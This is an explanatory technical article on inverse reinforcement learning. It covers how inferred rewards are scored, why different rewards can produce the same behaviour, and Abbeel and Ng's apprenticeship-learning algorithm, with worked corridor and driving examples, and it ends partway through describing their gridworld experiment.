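# Judging Whether an Inferred Reward Recovers an Expert's Behaviour: Tests in Gridworlds, Lunar Lander, Driving and Racing, and Atari

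## What is inferred and how it is scored

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function, a numerical description of what an agent is after, from records of the agent's behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Apprenticeship learning first infers a reward from the demonstrations of an expert, either a person or another computer program, and then trains a new agent, the apprentice, to act on that reward. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit Stuart Russell with introducing IRL in 1998 and note that Kalman had formulated essentially the same problem in control theory in 1964.

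Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is appealing because people can often demonstrate what they cannot write down. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes how IRL recovered an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features from recorded flights. Reinforcement learning on the resulting reward then taught a real remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) mentions particle accelerators, where operators judge what makes a good beam mostly by intuition.

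Researchers usually compare IRL methods in simulation, using gridworlds (small boards of squares), Lunar Lander (a simulated spacecraft touching down), driving and racing simulators, and Atari video games. In most of these tests, the experimenter knows the expert's reward but hides it from the method, and can then check the result against it. It is less obvious what one can conclude from a good result.

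### From demonstrations to an apprentice

Arora and Doshi explain the setting with a driver who has to merge onto a congested motorway. A state, $s$, describes the car's position, speed and distance from its neighbours at one moment. An action, $a$, is something the driver can do next, such as braking or accelerating. The transition function gives the probability of each next state after an action, and so covers everything outside the driver's control, including other cars. The reward, $r(s,a)$, is a number for how good it is to take that action in that state. They sketch a hand-written reward that gives +1 for an action that brings the two cars' speeds closer together near the junction and −1 for an action that pulls them apart. This reward leaves out the gaps to the cars in front and behind, so the designer would have to keep tuning it.

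A policy, $\pi$, gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the return is the sum of the rewards along it. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The expected return of a policy under a reward $r$ is

$$J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

The Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same expected sum for a driver who starts in state $s$, takes action $a$, and follows $\pi$ from then on. Braking before the merge loses a little time, but its Q-value is high if it prevents a collision three seconds later. An optimal policy always takes an action with the highest optimal Q-value, $Q^*(s,a)$.

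In apprenticeship learning, the researcher has all of this except the reward and sometimes the transition function. She collects demonstrations, which list states and the action the expert took in each. She chooses a form for the reward, such as a neural network or a weighted sum of features like speed and distance, and a model of how the expert's choices depend on the reward. An algorithm then searches for an inferred reward, $\hat r$, that makes the recorded choices sensible. Planning or reinforcement learning turns $\hat r$ into the apprentice policy, $\pi_A$.

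A common model is the Boltzmann-rational expert, who takes better actions exponentially more often:

$$p(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q^*(s,a')}}.$$

The rationality coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the expert prefers actions with higher Q-values. With two actions whose Q-values differ by 1 and $\beta=2$, the expert takes the better one about 88% of the time. The choice becomes random as $\beta$ approaches 0, and the expert makes fewer and fewer mistakes as $\beta$ grows.

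Four families of method recur in the experiments. Behavioural cloning uses supervised learning to train a model to predict the expert's action in each state, without inferring a reward. It serves as the baseline because an IRL method that cannot beat it has gained little from inferring a reward, at least in how well it acts.

Feature matching looks for a policy whose long-run totals of chosen features, such as seconds spent too close to another car, equal the expert's. Many policies can match these totals, so maximum-entropy IRL chooses the distribution over trajectories with the highest entropy, which requires the fewest assumptions beyond the matching totals.

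Adversarial methods train two networks against each other. A discriminator learns to tell the expert's trajectories from the apprentice's. The apprentice uses the discriminator's output as its reward, and learns to produce trajectories that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) builds on this idea to recover rewards that stay useful when the environment's dynamics change.

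Bayesian IRL infers a probability distribution over reward functions, called the reward posterior, whereas most other methods produce a single reward. It multiplies a prior by the Boltzmann probability of the demonstrations, $p(r\mid\mathcal D)\propto p(\mathcal D\mid r)\,p(r)$. The spread of the posterior shows where the demonstrations leave the reward uncertain, which helps in choosing cautious policies or deciding what to ask the expert next.

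### Three different claims

Once a researcher has an apprentice, she might claim that it takes the same actions as the expert in the same situations. She might claim only that it scores as well as the expert, even if its actions differ. Or she might claim that the inferred reward expresses what the expert wants.

An apprentice that acts exactly like the expert scores as well as the expert, but it can also match the expert's score by acting differently. For example, a driver can do equally well by merging just ahead of a lorry or just behind it. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) describes IRL as concerned with "why" an expert behaves in a certain way, and plain imitation with "how". It adds that an agent trained on the recovered reward may even outperform the expert, in which case the agent would not be acting like the expert. Neither equal behaviour nor an equal score establishes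 what the expert wants, since many reward functions can explain the same behaviour.

*Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception* (2024), which studies how to hide a reward from an observer, grades recovered rewards by how well they match the true one. The best rank all policies in the same order as the true reward, lesser ones share only its optimal policies, and the worst do neither. How close the match must be depends on how the reward will be used. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that, under its model of the expert, comparing policies does not require the exact reward as long as the transitions and the discount factor stay fixed. Predicting what happens after the transitions change does require it.

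### The standard measures

The plainest measure is return under the true reward $r^*$: let the apprentice act and add up $J_{r^*}(\pi_A)$. In a video game the game's own score usually plays the part of $r^*$. Raw returns have a different scale in every environment, so researchers often rescale them into a normalised return,

$$100\times\frac{J_{r^*}(\pi_A)-J_{r^*}(\pi_{\text{random}})}{J_{r^*}(\pi_{\text{ref}})-J_{r^*}(\pi_{\text{random}})},$$

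where a random policy scores 0 and the reference policy 100. Bajgar and colleagues use the optimal policy as the reference in their gridworlds. With an imperfect expert as the reference, an apprentice can exceed 100, and with either reference an apprentice worse than random falls below 0.

Regret is the optimal policy's true return minus the apprentice's, $J_{r^*}(\pi^*)-J_{r^*}(\pi_A)$. Arora and Doshi define a related measure, the inverse learning error, as $\lVert V^{\pi_E}-V^{\pi_A}\rVert_p$, where $V$ lists the expected true return from each starting state and $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy. This error can be zero for two policies that act differently, provided both are optimal. As they acknowledge, it can only be used in tests where the true reward is already known.

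Another related measure is the expected value difference, whose meaning depends on which policy is scored. Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates*, compute it in two ways. First, they score the optimal policy for the inferred reward by the true reward, and treat the result as evidence about the reward. Second, they score the policy that the method itself outputs, and treat the result as evidence about the policy. They call this second version stochastic expected value difference. *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the first version, with rewards drawn from the posterior.

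An apprentice can earn a high return even when the inferred reward is poor. AVRIL, a Bayesian method from 2021, learns a reward model and a network of Q-values together, with only a soft constraint linking them. According to Bajgar and colleagues, its apprentice acts on the Q-values. A high return is therefore evidence that the Q-network is good, and that the reward model is good only to the extent that the constraint holds.

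Regret also reflects chance outcomes in the demonstrations. In *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) tested their method on FrozenLake, a 16-square board on which moves have random outcomes. The inverse learning error never settled at zero, however many demonstrations they added. Even an optimal policy reached the goal in only about 82% of episodes. When they kept only the successful episodes as demonstrations, the error went to zero.

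Action agreement is the share of states in which apprentice and expert choose the same action:

$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\mathbf 1\left[\pi_A(s)=\pi_E(s)\right].$$

Researchers need the expert's full policy to compute this score over every state. They can compute it from the demonstrations alone by counting only the states that appear there, but the score then does not cover states the expert never visited.

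Held-out action likelihood also takes confidence into account. The researcher sets aside some demonstrations, trains on the rest, and averages the log-probability of the expert's actions in the held-out set, $\frac1N\sum_i\log \pi_A(a_i\mid s_i)$. Values nearer zero are better. If a method outputs Q-values, the researcher must also assume a way to turn them into probabilities, such as the Boltzmann formula, so the result depends partly on $\beta$.

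The distance between feature expectations measures how far a policy's long-run feature totals are from the expert's. For a vector of features $\phi$, the feature expectations of a policy $\pi$ are $\mu(\pi)=\mathbb E_\pi[\sum_t\gamma^t\phi(s_t,a_t)]$. The distance between a policy $\pi_A$ and the expert $\pi_E$ is $\lVert\mu(\pi_A)-\mu(\pi_E)\rVert_2$, with $\mu(\pi_E)$ estimated from the demonstrations. If the true reward is a weighted sum of the same features, $r^*=w^\top\phi$, then $J_{r^*}(\pi)=w^\top\mu(\pi)$, so policies with equal feature expectations have equal returns. This is no longer guaranteed if the researcher has left out a feature that the expert cares about.

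| Measure | What the researcher needs | Claim it bears on most directly |
|---|---|---|
| Return | True reward | Scores as well |
| Normalised return | True reward, a random policy and a reference policy | Scores as well |
| Regret of the apprentice policy | True reward and its optimal policy | Scores as well |
| Regret after optimising the inferred reward afresh | True reward and its optimal policy | Inferred reward has good optimal policies |
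| Action agreement | Expert's policy, or demonstrations only | Acts alike |
| Held-out action likelihood | Demonstrations only | Acts alike |
| Distance between feature expectations | Demonstrations and a choice of features | Similar totals; equal score if the features suffice |

When the demonstrators are real people, their true reward is unknown, so an inferred reward can only be scored against their demonstrations. Snoswell and colleagues had this problem with taxi journeys in Porto, on a road network of 292,604 segments. They predicted the most likely route for each journey in a held-out set and reported what percentage of its distance matched the real route, along with how far apart the two routes' features were. These scores measure how closely the predictions resemble the drivers' behaviour, not how good a route was by the driver's own standards.

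### When agreement misleads

Suppose a commute consists of 100 stretches of road, and on each one the driver either keeps speed or brakes. The tenth stretch is a merge, where braking earns 1 point and keeping speed causes a crash, which loses 50 points and ends the trip. On the other 99 stretches, keeping speed earns 1 point and braking earns 0. Rewards are not discounted. The expert brakes only at the merge and gets a return of 100. A policy that picks actions at random gets an average return of 2.5.

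| Apprentice | Action agreement | Return | Normalised return | Feature distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the expert except at the merge | 99% | −41 | −44.6 | 91 |
| Brakes needlessly on 20 stretches | 80% | 80 | 79.5 | 20 |
| Brakes needlessly on 95 stretches | 5% | 5 | 2.6 | 95 |

The apprentice with 99% agreement collects 9 points, crashes, and ends up well below a random driver. Its regret is 141.

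Held-out likelihood can mislead in the same way. Suppose one apprentice gives the expert's action probability 0.99 everywhere except at the merge, where it gives 0.01, and another gives it 0.9 everywhere. The first apprentice nearly always crashes, and its expected return is about −40, compared with about 77 for the second. Yet the first has the better average log-likelihood, about −0.056 compared with about −0.105.

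The distance in the last column of the table is based on counts of two features, stretches driven correctly and crashes. By that measure, the crashing apprentice is closer to the expert than the very slow one, although its return is 46 points lower. A crash counts no more than a stretch of road because the distance is calculated without the reward weights.

The same thing happens in experiments. Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin (2012), in *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, warn that agreement "can be sometimes misleading", because a wrong action at a critical point can be disastrous and some states have more than one optimal action. They compared three methods on a simulated sailing task, where a boat must reach a goal quickly in a changing wind. The expert's return was −11.76. One version of their maximum-likelihood method agreed with the expert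 in 93.91% of states and had the same return to two decimals. One version of a rival method, policy matching, had the same level of agreement but a return of −416. Another version of policy matching agreed in 90.90% of states and had a return of −1,630, while a third method agreed in only 85.43% but had a better return, −395.

The experimenters found that most of the loss came from a small number of moves against the wind. The true reward put a weight of −100,000 on sailing into the wind, against weights of −1 to −4 on the other directions. Ignoring discounting, and if each such move incurs the full penalty, about one of them in every 250 voyages would lower the return from −12 to −416. The example therefore also counts slightly against return as a measure, because a gap that looks enormous may reflect a very rare mistake and the size of a penalty that the experimenters took from an earlier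 study.

A perfect return doesn't establish what the expert wants either. In the commute example, suppose the inferred reward gives 1 point for each stretch driven correctly and 0 for a crash. Its optimal policy is exactly the expert's, so an apprentice that optimises it will show 100% agreement and zero regret. Yet it gives the crashing driver 9 points and the very slow driver 5, while the true reward ranks the slow driver far above the crashing one.

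## Why the same behaviour can come from different rewards

In the commute example, an apprentice could drive exactly like the expert while optimising the wrong reward. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give three reasons for this. A constant reward makes every policy optimal, including the expert's. Multiplying a reward by a positive number leaves behaviour unchanged. The expert's behaviour may also be optimal under two quite different rewards. A corridor of four cells shows how this works and when it matters.

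### Four rewards for one corridor

The corridor has a wall to the left of cell 1 and an exit at cell 4, where the episode ends. In cells 1 to 3 the agent can move left or right, but moving left in cell 1 leaves it there. The true reward is +10 for entering the exit and 0 for every other move, and the discount factor is 0.9. The expert always moves right, so its discounted return is 10 from cell 3, 0.9 × 10 = 9 from cell 2, and 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 from cell 1.

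Suppose a researcher who has watched the expert considers three other rewards. The zero reward gives 0 for every move. The move penalty gives −1 for every move until the episode ends. The shaped reward gives 0 for each move right, and −0.81, −1.71 and −1.9 for moving left from cells 1, 2 and 3. The table lists the Q-values of moving right and left under each reward, assuming the agent acts optimally afterwards.

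| Reward | Cell 1, right / left | Cell 2, right / left | Cell 3, right / left |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 8.1 / 7.29 | 9 / 7.29 | 10 / 8.1 |
| Zero reward | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Move penalty | −2.71 / −3.44 | −1.9 / −3.44 | −1 / −2.71 |
| Shaped reward | 0 / −0.81 | 0 / −1.71 | 0 / −1.9 |

Under all four rewards, moving right is never worse than moving left, so "always right" is optimal. Under the zero reward, every other policy is also optimal, including pushing against the wall forever. An apprentice trained on the move penalty or the shaped reward would have 100% action agreement and zero regret.

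If the wall is replaced with a pit that ends the episode with a true reward of 0, the best policy is still to go right. But under the move penalty, an agent in cell 1 gets −1 for falling into the pit and −2.71 for walking to the exit, so it chooses the pit and gets a true return of 0 instead of 8.1. From cell 2, the pit and the exit are equally far away, so the agent is indifferent. Under the shaped reward, the agent still goes right from every cell because only moving left is penalised.

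The move penalty is the same for every move, but it favours the shortest route to the exit because it stops when the episode ends. If it continued after the exit, every policy would receive a total penalty of 10, and all policies would be equally good. Adding a constant to the reward leaves the best policies unchanged only if the task never ends, or if the researcher also adds the constant to the state the agent stays in after the end.

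### The set of rewards that fit

The rewards that make "always right" optimal are easy to describe. Write $r(s,R)$ and $r(s,L)$ for the rewards of moving right and left from cell $s$. An agent that always moves right has values $V_3=r(3,R)$, $V_2=r(2,R)+0.9V_3$ and $V_1=r(1,R)+0.9V_2$. This policy is optimal exactly when a single move left never pays:

$$r(1,L)\le 0.1V_1,\qquad r(2,L)\le V_2-0.9V_1,\qquad r(3,L)\le V_3-0.9V_2.$$

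These are only three inequalities on six numbers, so the researcher can choose any rewards for moving right and then set the rewards for moving left low enough to satisfy them. For instance, she could give −50 for each move right, −20 for pushing against the wall, 0 for moving left from cell 2 and +30 for moving left from cell 3. This reward function punishes every step towards the exit and rewards the agent for turning back just before it. "Always right" is still the only optimal policy, because an agent that turns back has to repeat steps to the right and receives the −50 penalty again for each one.

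Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised this set of feasible rewards in general. Their basic result assumes a finite number of states, known transitions, a reward that depends only on the state, and a deterministic optimal policy that the researcher knows in full. Call the expert's action in each state $a_1$, and let $P_a$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under action $a$. The policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action $a$,

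$$(P_{a_1}-P_a)(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}r\succeq 0,$$

where $\succeq$ means that the inequality holds in every state. The vector $(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}r$ contains the value of each state under the expert's policy. The condition therefore requires the expert's action to lead, on average, to a next state at least as valuable as any other action would. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives it from the fact that an optimal action has the highest Q-value. A constant reward gives exactly zero on the left-hand side, so it always belongs to the set.

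Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward from the set that most clearly separates the expert's policy from the alternatives. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, they added a penalty on the absolute size of the rewards, which favours rewards that are non-zero in only a few states. This criterion rules out the zero reward but isn't guaranteed to select the true one. In the corridor, where rewards belong to moves rather than states, the true reward and the shaped reward separate right from left by the same amounts (0.81, 1.71 and 1.9). But the absolute rewards add up to 10 for the true reward and only 4.42 for the shaped one, so the criterion selects the shaped reward.

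### Potential shaping

The shaped reward comes from a general recipe. Assign each state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, with $\Phi=0$ wherever the episode ends. Then add the discounted change in potential to the reward of every move:

$$r'(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where $s'$ is the next state. For the corridor the potentials are the true values, 8.1, 9 and 10. Moving right from cell 1 then gives 0 + 0.9 × 9 − 8.1 = 0, and pushing against the wall gives 0 + 0.9 × 8.1 − 8.1 = −0.81. According to the lecture notes *Reward Shaping*, using the optimal values as potentials always brings the new optimal values to zero.

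Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that potential shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Each move in a run adds the potential of the state it enters, and the next move subtracts that same potential. After these terms cancel, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, where $\Phi(s_0)$ is the potential of the starting state, which the agent can't influence. Every run from cell 1 therefore loses 8.1. The best run's return falls from 8.1 to 0, and the return of a run that never leaves the wall falls from 0 to −8.1.

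The proof holds for any transitions, so shaping is also safe when the environment changes, as long as two conditions are met. The discount factor must stay the same, since it appears in the formula, and the researcher must calculate the shaping term from the state the agent actually reaches. She breaks the second condition if she stores the shaped reward as a table of cells and buttons. If someone then swaps the buttons so that "right" moves the agent left, the table still gives 0 for pressing "right", and the agent ends up permanently against the wall.

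Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that without further assumptions about the environment, any change to a reward other than potential shaping or multiplication by a positive number can produce bad policies in some environment. In a single known environment, many other changes are safe, as the perverse reward shows.

This explains why the move penalty failed. Multiplying the true reward by 0.9 and shaping it with a potential of 10 in cells 1 to 3 gives 0 + 9 − 10 = −1 for an ordinary move and 9 + 0 − 10 = −1 for entering the exit. Both values equal the move penalty, so the move penalty is as good as the true reward in the walled corridor. But the same formula gives −10 for falling into the pit, where the move penalty gives −1. This difference causes all the harm, and no demonstration in the walled corridor could include a fall into the pit.

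### What an imperfect expert reveals

An expert who sometimes makes mistakes reveals more about the reward than a perfect one, because how often the expert makes a mistake depends on how much reward it loses. Under the true reward, the Boltzmann-rational expert with $\beta=1$ moves right 69%, 85% and 87% of the time in cells 1, 2 and 3. Under the move penalty it moves right 67%, 82% and 85% of the time, and under the zero reward 50% of the time in every cell.

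The zero reward is now easy to rule out, but the move penalty is harder. In cell 2 the researcher needs over 900 observations before the gap between 85% and 82% amounts to two standard errors. She also has to know $\beta$, since an expert with the move penalty and $\beta=1.11$ behaves exactly like one with the true reward and $\beta=1$. She can never rule out the shaped reward, because it produces the same percentages as the true reward whatever $\beta$ is.

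Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the full set of feasible rewards for a closely related model. Their expert maximises return plus $\lambda$ times the entropy of its choices, so it likes to keep its behaviour varied, and $\lambda$ plays the part of $1/\beta$. They assume finitely many states and actions, and a researcher who knows the transitions, the discount factor, $\lambda$ and the expert's exact probabilities. For any function $v$ of the state, there is then exactly one reward that produces the observed policy and has $v$ as its values:

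$$r(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

The researcher can choose $v$ freely, so one number per state remains undetermined. In the corridor, the reward consists of six numbers. The policy's probabilities account for three of them, and the potentials of the three cells account for the other three. Cao and colleagues trace the problem to the Q-value, which combines an action's immediate reward with the value of what follows, because the expert's choices show only the combination.

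### Further observations that settle the matter

Watching a second expert with the same reward but a different discount factor can separate the two parts of the Q-value. Suppose this expert has a discount factor of 0.5 and $\beta=1$. Under the true reward, it moves right 78%, 98% and 99.9% of the time in the three cells. If the shaped reward were the true one, with the same numbers as before, it would still do so 69%, 85% and 87% of the time. Anyone who watches both experts can therefore reject the shaped reward.

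Cao and colleagues proved that two such experts, with different discount factors or different transitions, determine the reward up to a constant if their environments differ enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states this condition in terms of shaping. Identification fails if shaping the reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second can give the same shaped reward in both.

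Using two discount factors meets the condition in the corridor, but using one expert who faces the wall and another who faces the pit does not. Comparing those two experts forces the potential of cell 1 to equal that of the pit, which is 0, but leaves the potentials of cells 2 and 3 free. Cao and colleagues warn that even when the condition holds, small errors in the estimated policies can produce large errors in the reward if the equations are close to failing it. They credit Amin and Singh, and a later paper by Amin and others, with a similar result for experts who make no mistakes: watching the expert in several well-chosen environments identifies a state-only reward up to scale and an added constant.

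A known deadline, like a second expert, can help distinguish rewards that lead to the same behaviour. In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) studied entropy-seeking experts in episodes with a fixed number of steps, deterministic transitions and a single starting state. The expert's choice on the last step reflects only the immediate reward, because nothing follows it. With $\lambda=1$, an expert in cell 3 with one move left would go right almost every time under the true reward, but only 87% of the time under the shaped one.

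Kim and colleagues proved that in this setting the researcher can always recover the expert's preferences between whole runs from the same start, up to a constant. The researcher can also recover the reward of each single move if the expert can reach every combination of state and action in exactly the same number of steps and episodes last at least twice that long. If every combination can also be reached from every other, the first condition is necessary too, and it holds whenever the agent can stay put in some state. In the corridor, the wall makes this possible. Kim and colleagues advise a neuroscientist who wants to infer what a mouse values in a maze to let the mouse stand still.

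The result can fail when transitions are random. Kim and colleagues describe an agent that lands in a random state whatever it does. Its choices make no difference, so it acts at random whether or not one state carries a large reward. Cao and colleagues extended the positive result to random transitions, provided different sequences of actions lead to sufficiently different patterns of visits.

The researcher can also narrow the set by assuming that the reward depends only on the state. This rules out the shaped reward, which in cell 1 gives 0 for one action and −0.81 for the other. Call two states linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state. With deterministic transitions and an entropy-seeking expert, Cao and colleagues proved that a state-only reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when chains of such links connect all the states. The corridor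 meets this condition, since cell 1 leads to cells 1 and 2, cell 2 to cells 1 and 3, and cell 3 to cells 2 and 4. Their proof tightened a result from Fu, Luo and Levine's work on adversarial IRL, whose conditions on the actions they found imprecise. The assumption may be false, for example if a driver dislikes the act of braking. The researcher can sometimes detect this from the data, because many policies fit no state-only reward.

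None of this has solved the problem in practice. In *Learning True Objectives*, Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues (2024) still call identifiability a significant challenge.

### When the ambiguity does no harm

One could argue that it doesn't matter which feasible reward the method finds if the apprentice stays in the expert's environment, because with any of them the apprentice will do what the expert would have done.

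Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, made this precise by calling data sufficient for a given use if any two rewards that would have produced the same data also give the same result in that use. They largely agree with the reply, since in a fixed environment, demonstrations from optimal, Boltzmann-rational or entropy-seeking experts are sufficient for computing an optimal policy. But the theorems depend on conditions that are easy to overlook.

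Skalse and colleagues assume that an optimal expert takes each of its optimal actions some of the time. This rules out the zero reward, because an expert with that reward would sometimes move left. If an expert could instead always choose the same one of several equally good actions, the zero reward would still fit its behaviour, and an apprentice trained on that reward could do anything, even in the original corridor.

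The apprentice must also start where the expert started. Suppose the expert always begins in cell 2 and so never visits cell 1. A reward that adds 0.85 for each push against the wall fits the demonstrations perfectly, because from cell 2, going to the exit is worth 9 and going back to push against the wall is worth 7.65. But an apprentice that starts in cell 1 gets 8.5 for staying there and 8.1 for leaving, so it never leaves.

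The theorems concern optimal policies, but Skalse and colleagues point out that people often use reinforcement learning algorithms that are not guaranteed to find one, so it may be wise to ask for a reward that ranks all policies correctly. Shaping preserves the whole ranking, but the perverse reward changes it. Suppose an agent starts in cell 1 and always goes right in cells 1 and 3, but turns back nine times out of ten in cell 2. Its true return is about 3, while an agent that pushes against the wall forever gets 0. Under the perverse reward, their returns are −216 and −200, so an algorithm choosing between them would pick the second agent, which never gets out.

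The results also assume unlimited data and a correct model of how the expert chooses. Skalse and colleagues doubt that real demonstrators fit the standard models exactly.

If all these conditions hold, the reply is right about the apprentice's behaviour, but it does not help a researcher who wants the reward for another purpose. Kim and colleagues mention a bank that wants to predict how its customers will behave in a different economic climate. That prediction requires a reward that is still correct after the environment changes, which is why some experimenters train new agents on the inferred reward under altered conditions.

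Skalse and colleagues show that a reward that produces the original behaviour may not do so once the environment's dynamics change. Suppose the floor of cell 1 is slippery, so an attempt to move right succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise leaves the agent in place. Now add +5 to the reward for a successful step and −20 for a slip. The average change is 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 20 = 0, so the Q-values stay the same, as does the behaviour of any expert who chooses by them. But once the floor is dry, the agent collects 5 every time it moves from cell 1 to cell 2. From cell 1, shuttling between these cells is worth about 26.3, against 13.1 for going straight to the exit, so an agent trained on this reward never leaves, wherever it starts.

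They prove that wherever the transition probabilities change, a reward can fit the old Q-values perfectly and still have any average value in the new environment. The result depends on letting the reward vary with the state the agent lands in. If the researcher can rule that out, this source of ambiguity disappears, though potential shaping may remain.

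## Abbeel and Ng's 2004 experiments in a gridworld and a car simulator

If many rewards explain the same behaviour, a researcher can try to do as well as the expert without finding the right reward. Abbeel and Ng showed how to do this in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), and tried it in a gridworld and a car simulator that other researchers later reused.

Abbeel and Ng assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of known state features, $r^*(s)=w^*\cdot\phi(s)$. Each feature lies between 0 and 1, and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. Because the reward is linear in the features, policies with equal feature expectations have equal expected returns. The algorithm therefore searches for a policy whose feature expectations match the expert's, and it infers rewards only to find such a policy.

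### How the algorithm works

Take a three-lane road with a discount factor of 0.9 and two features, one for being in the right-hand lane and one for being in the middle lane. A car that never leaves the right-hand lane has feature expectations (10, 0). The researcher averages the discounted totals over the expert's demonstrations and gets (6, 2). She picks any policy to start from, say one with feature expectations (2, 5), and then repeats these steps:

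1. Find the weights, of length at most 1, on which the expert most outperforms all the policies found so far. If $\mu_E$ is the expert's feature expectations and $\mu_j$ those of policy $j$, the margin is
$$t=\max_{\lVert w\rVert_2\le 1}\;\min_j\; w\cdot(\mu_E-\mu_j).$$
2. Stop if the margin is no larger than a chosen tolerance $\epsilon$.
3. Otherwise, train a policy that is optimal for the reward $w\cdot\phi(s)$, compute its feature expectations, and add it to the list.

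In the first round, the expert's feature expectations differ from the starting policy's by (4, −3). The best weights point in that direction, (0.8, −0.6), and the margin is 5. Suppose that training on them produces a driver who keeps to the right, with feature expectations (8, 1). Under these weights, the new driver scores 5.8 and the expert 3.6. In the second round, the weights must score the expert above both policies. The best ones are about (−0.55, −0.83), with a margin of 0.28. The first inferred reward therefore favours the right-hand lane and the second penalises it, although the expert hasn't changed, because each set of weights only corrects the error that remains.

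Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes the weights as a classifier that separates the expert from every policy found so far. Training then searches for a policy that the classifier labels as the expert, much as later adversarial methods do.

Abbeel and Ng gave two versions of the algorithm. The max-margin version solves step 1 exactly, with the same calculation that a support vector machine, a standard classifier, uses to separate two groups of points. The projection version is simpler and keeps a single running mixture of the policies found so far. Each round, it draws a line from the mixture's feature expectations to the newest policy's and moves the mixture to the point on that line closest to the expert's. The next weights are the expert's feature expectations minus the mixture's. In the example, the mixture moves 69% of the way from (2, 5) to (8, 1), to about (6.15,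 2.23). Up to this point both versions find the same weights, apart from their length. They can differ from the third policy onwards, because the max-margin version can rebalance all the policies, while the projection version can only blend the newest one into the old mixture.

To act on a mixture, the apprentice draws one policy at random at the start of each episode and follows it to the end. Here it would draw the right-hand driver in 69% of episodes. The researcher can also look through the policies and choose one by hand.

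Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2020), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, showed that the projection version is equivalent to the Frank-Wolfe method, a general optimisation method from 1956. It minimises half the squared distance between the two sets of feature expectations, and the reward weights are the direction in which that quantity falls fastest. The weights shrink as the match improves, and if the match were perfect, the next inferred reward would be zero everywhere.

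### What the guarantee covers

Suppose the researcher stops when the apprentice's feature expectations are (5.9, 2.1). For any weights of length at most 1, the returns of apprentice and expert then differ by

$$|w\cdot\mu_A-w\cdot\mu_E|\le\lVert w\rVert_2\,\lVert\mu_A-\mu_E\rVert_2\le\sqrt{0.1^2+0.1^2}\approx0.14.$$

If the true weights are (1, 0), so that only the right-hand lane is rewarded, the expert gets 6 and the apprentice 5.9. If the weights are (−1, 0), so that the right-hand lane is penalised, the expert gets −6 and the apprentice −5.9. The bound holds in both cases, so it can't show which weights are the expert's. Abbeel and Ng acknowledge that "our algorithm does not necessarily recover the underlying reward function correctly".

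With the weights (−1, 0), the expert would be a poor driver by its own standards, but the guarantee still applies because it doesn't assume the expert is optimal. As Syed and Schapire point out in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), the apprentice will perform close to the expert's level even when that level is poor. Abbeel and Ng show that if the features don't capture the whole reward, the apprentice's possible shortfall grows in proportion to the largest part the features miss.

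The expert's feature expectations are themselves an estimate. To get within $\epsilon$ of the expert's return with probability at least $1-\delta$, Abbeel and Ng prove that it is enough to observe

$$m\ge\frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

demonstrations, where $k$ is the number of features. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, returns can be as high as 100. Suppose the researcher has 64 features and accepts an error of 10 on this scale, with a 10% chance of failure. The first factor is 128 ÷ 0.01 = 12,800 and the logarithm is about 7.15, so she needs about 92,000 demonstrations. Halving the error would take four times as many. Syed and Schapire proved a bound for their own algorithm without the factor $k$, and thought that the same analysis would work for Abbeel and Ng's. For these numbers, and with no other sources of error, it comes to about 13,000.

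### The gridworld

Both figures are worst-case guarantees, and the gridworld experiment shows how far they can be from actual results. Abbeel and Ng divided a board of 128 by 128 cells into 64 regions of 16 by 16 cells. Each region had its own feature, equal to 1 inside the region and 0 outside. The agent could try to move in four directions, but 30% of the time it moved in a random direction instead. The discount factor was 0.99, and episodes started in a random cell.

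Abbeel and Ng gave each region a random reward weight, with a 90% chance of zero and otherwise a value between 0 and 1, then scaled the weights to add up to 1. They discarded boards with fewer than two rewarding regions. The expert followed the optimal policy.

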